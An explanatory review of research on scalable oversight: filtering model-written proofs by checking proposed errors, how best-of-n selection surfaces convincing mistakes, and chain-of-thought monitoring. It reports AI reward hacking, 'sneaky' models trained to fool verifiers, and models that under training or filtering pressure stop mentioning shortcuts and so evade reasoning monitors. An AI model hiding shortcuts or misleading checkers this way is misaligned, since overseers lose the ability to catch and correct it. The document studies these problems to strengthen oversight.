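In research mathematics, people usually have to make the final decision, and models can write proofs much faster than experts can read them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, try to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while losing very few valid ones. Their method separates finding a possible error from judging it:

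1. A model divides the proof into parts, and those parts into smaller ones.
2. It examines the whole proof and each part, and lists specific errors that might invalidate the argument.
3. A second step checks each proposed error 16 times, deciding whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.
4. The program rejects the proof if at least one proposed error gets enough votes.

In their most realistic test, Nie and colleagues set the thresholds using 100 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. They then applied them to 50 valid and 58 invalid solutions to other Putnam problems. They compared this method with a vote among 16 judgements of each whole solution by the same model.

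| Target for rejecting valid solutions | Method | Valid solutions rejected | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Vote on the whole solution | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 |
| 5% | Check proposed errors | 2 of 50 | 45 of 58 |
| 10% | Vote on the whole solution | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 |
| 10% | Check proposed errors | 3 of 50 | 47 of 58 |

The gap at the 5% target exaggerates the difference between voting and checking proposed errors. At least two of the 100 valid solutions used for calibration had received 16 out of 16 votes for rejection. Staying within the target would have required a threshold above 16 votes, so voting could not reject any solutions. When Nie and colleagues chose the best threshold on the test set itself, voting rejected 38% of the invalid solutions and checking proposed errors rejected 70%.

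Differences in style may also have made the valid and invalid Putnam solutions easier to separate, because the valid ones were official and the invalid ones came from language models. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote both kinds, the gap between voting and checking errors was smaller but still clear, at 69% for voting and 85% for checking errors. More voting is unlikely to close the gap, since going from 16 votes to 64 brought no improvement on the Putnam solutions.

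Nie and colleagues also give a formula for the work left to people. If a share $p$ of all candidates are valid, and the verifier rejects a share $v$ of the valid ones and $w$ of the invalid ones, the average number of proofs an expert must read for each valid proof that survives is

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-w)}{p(1-v)}.$$

Suppose one proof in 100 is valid. Without a filter, experts read 100 proofs for each valid one. At the rates from the 10% target, they read 72 after the vote and 21 after the check of proposed errors. This helps an overseer, but the formula counts proofs rather than hours, and the invalid proofs that survive probably have subtler mistakes and take longer to judge.

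Nie and colleagues also applied the method, with stronger models, to 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. In each one, it found mistakes that human experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after corrections. A proposed error is more helpful to an expert than a low score because it gives them a specific step to check.

### The most convincing mistake

Better selection can reduce the number of wrong answers a reviewer sees and still increase the number the reviewer misses. Suppose a generator attempts 100 problems. It can never solve 20 of them, and each attempt at one of the other 80 has a 75% chance of being right. A reviewer recognises every correct answer and notices the mistake in 90% of wrong ones, but the other 10% are convincing enough to pass.

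Now add a best-of-8 step whose scorer ranks correct answers first, convincing mistakes second and obvious mistakes last.

| Out of 100 problems | One attempt | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 80 |
| Mistakes the reviewer notices | 36 | 9 |
| Mistakes the reviewer misses | 4 | 11 |

Selection halves the number of wrong answers but almost triples the number that the reviewer misses. On each of the 20 problems that the generator can't solve, all eight candidates are wrong, and there is a 57% chance that at least one is convincing. These numbers are invented, but the ranking is plausible, since developers train reward models on the judgements of people who can be fooled in the same ways. *MaxProof* describes a real case in which a judge model preferred a badly flawed proof, for its style, to a nearly complete one.

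The rejected candidates could help the reviewer. When the generator can't solve a problem, its eight answers will often disagree, and a reviewer who sees only the selected answer misses that warning.

Another approach is to make the answers easier to check, a property researchers call legibility. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to get grade-school mathematics problems right could make its solutions harder to follow. They then trained it in a game with a small verifier model. A "helpful" version of the model was trained to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" version to write wrong ones that it would accept.

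As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. This result comes from a training method, but it suggests that selecting answers a weak checker finds convincing makes a reviewer's job easier only if the generator isn't also producing answers that mislead the checker.

Kirchner and colleagues measured how well people judged the answers, but recent work on selection mostly uses less direct measures. Ramesh and Huang, and Wachi and colleagues, report how many selected answers pass tests or satisfy a classifier. Nie and colleagues' benchmarks measure how many proofs are removed before anyone reads them. None of these three papers compares reviewers who see only the winning answer with reviewers who also see the rejected candidates, the scores or the proposed errors. Such an experiment could measure the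 value for oversight directly by counting the serious mistakes each group catches per hour.

Testing whether a selection record helps people notice flaws would require answers whose flaws the experimenters already know. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that researchers usually detect reward hacking through human inspection or judge models, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds known loopholes into programming tasks, so that software can detect whether an agent has used one. The same tasks could be used to test selection records.

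### Filtering on written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can reveal a shortcut that is not visible in its answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a second model could detect reward hacking in programming tasks much better when it read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. Developers may therefore want a selection program to reject any candidate whose reasoning mentions a shortcut.

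Training against a model's reasoning is known to be risky. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi argues that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour, because the model learns to hide the misbehaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a recent example in which a small training run, not part of any production model, put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

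According to the passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

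If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them in the solutions, 1,000 shortcuts at the start would have become 1,260 at the end, and the number left unmentioned would have risen from 112 to 459. The number mentioned would have fallen from 888 to 801, so someone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

This result is about training. Filtering doesn't change the generator's weights, so the generator can't learn to hide its shortcuts from the filter. But the filter does change which shortcuts reach the user.

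Suppose a generator takes a shortcut in 10% of its answers and fails to mention it in 11.2% of those cases. A filter that rejects every answer that mentions a shortcut, and no others, leaves shortcuts in 1.2% of the accepted answers. That is a large improvement, but an overseer can no longer find any shortcuts by reading the reasoning in accepted answers, because none of the remaining ones are mentioned there.

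The improvement disappears if the program then picks the highest-scoring answer and the scorer rates shortcuts above other answers, as a faulty test suite might. Unstated shortcuts make up 1.12% of the generator's answers, so the chance that at least one is in the pool, and is therefore selected, is 8.6% with eight candidates and 51% with 64. Filtering and selection together can make unstated shortcuts much more common among returned answers without any learning.

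Filtering can also affect training indirectly, because developers sometimes use accepted answers as training examples for the next model. With the filter above, that model would see few shortcuts, which is good, but the reasoning would not mention any of the shortcuts it did see. Whether the model would become more honest or just less likely to mention its shortcuts is an empirical question. Developers who repeatedly adjust prompts or choose between model versions to get more answers past the filter also favor reasoning that passes it, though this works more slowly. And an agent that can read why the system rejected an earlier attempt may leave out the sentence that revealed the shortcut when it tries again.

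Leaving the reasoning out of the filter doesn't entirely remove the problem if the model is trained afterwards. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments that penalised certain words only in a model's final output. Because the output depends on the reasoning before it, training can also reinforce reasoning that avoids those words.

An overseer who filters on reasoning should therefore keep the rejected candidates away from the generator and compare the reasoning with an independent check of the answers. If the reasoning states fewer shortcuts but the check finds as many as before, the model is probably disclosing less rather than behaving better. A more cautious developer could use the reasoning only to alert people and select answers by other means. In the example, that would keep the warning signs visible in returned answers but give up the drop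 in shortcuts from 10% to 1.2%, unless someone acted on the alerts before the answers reached users.
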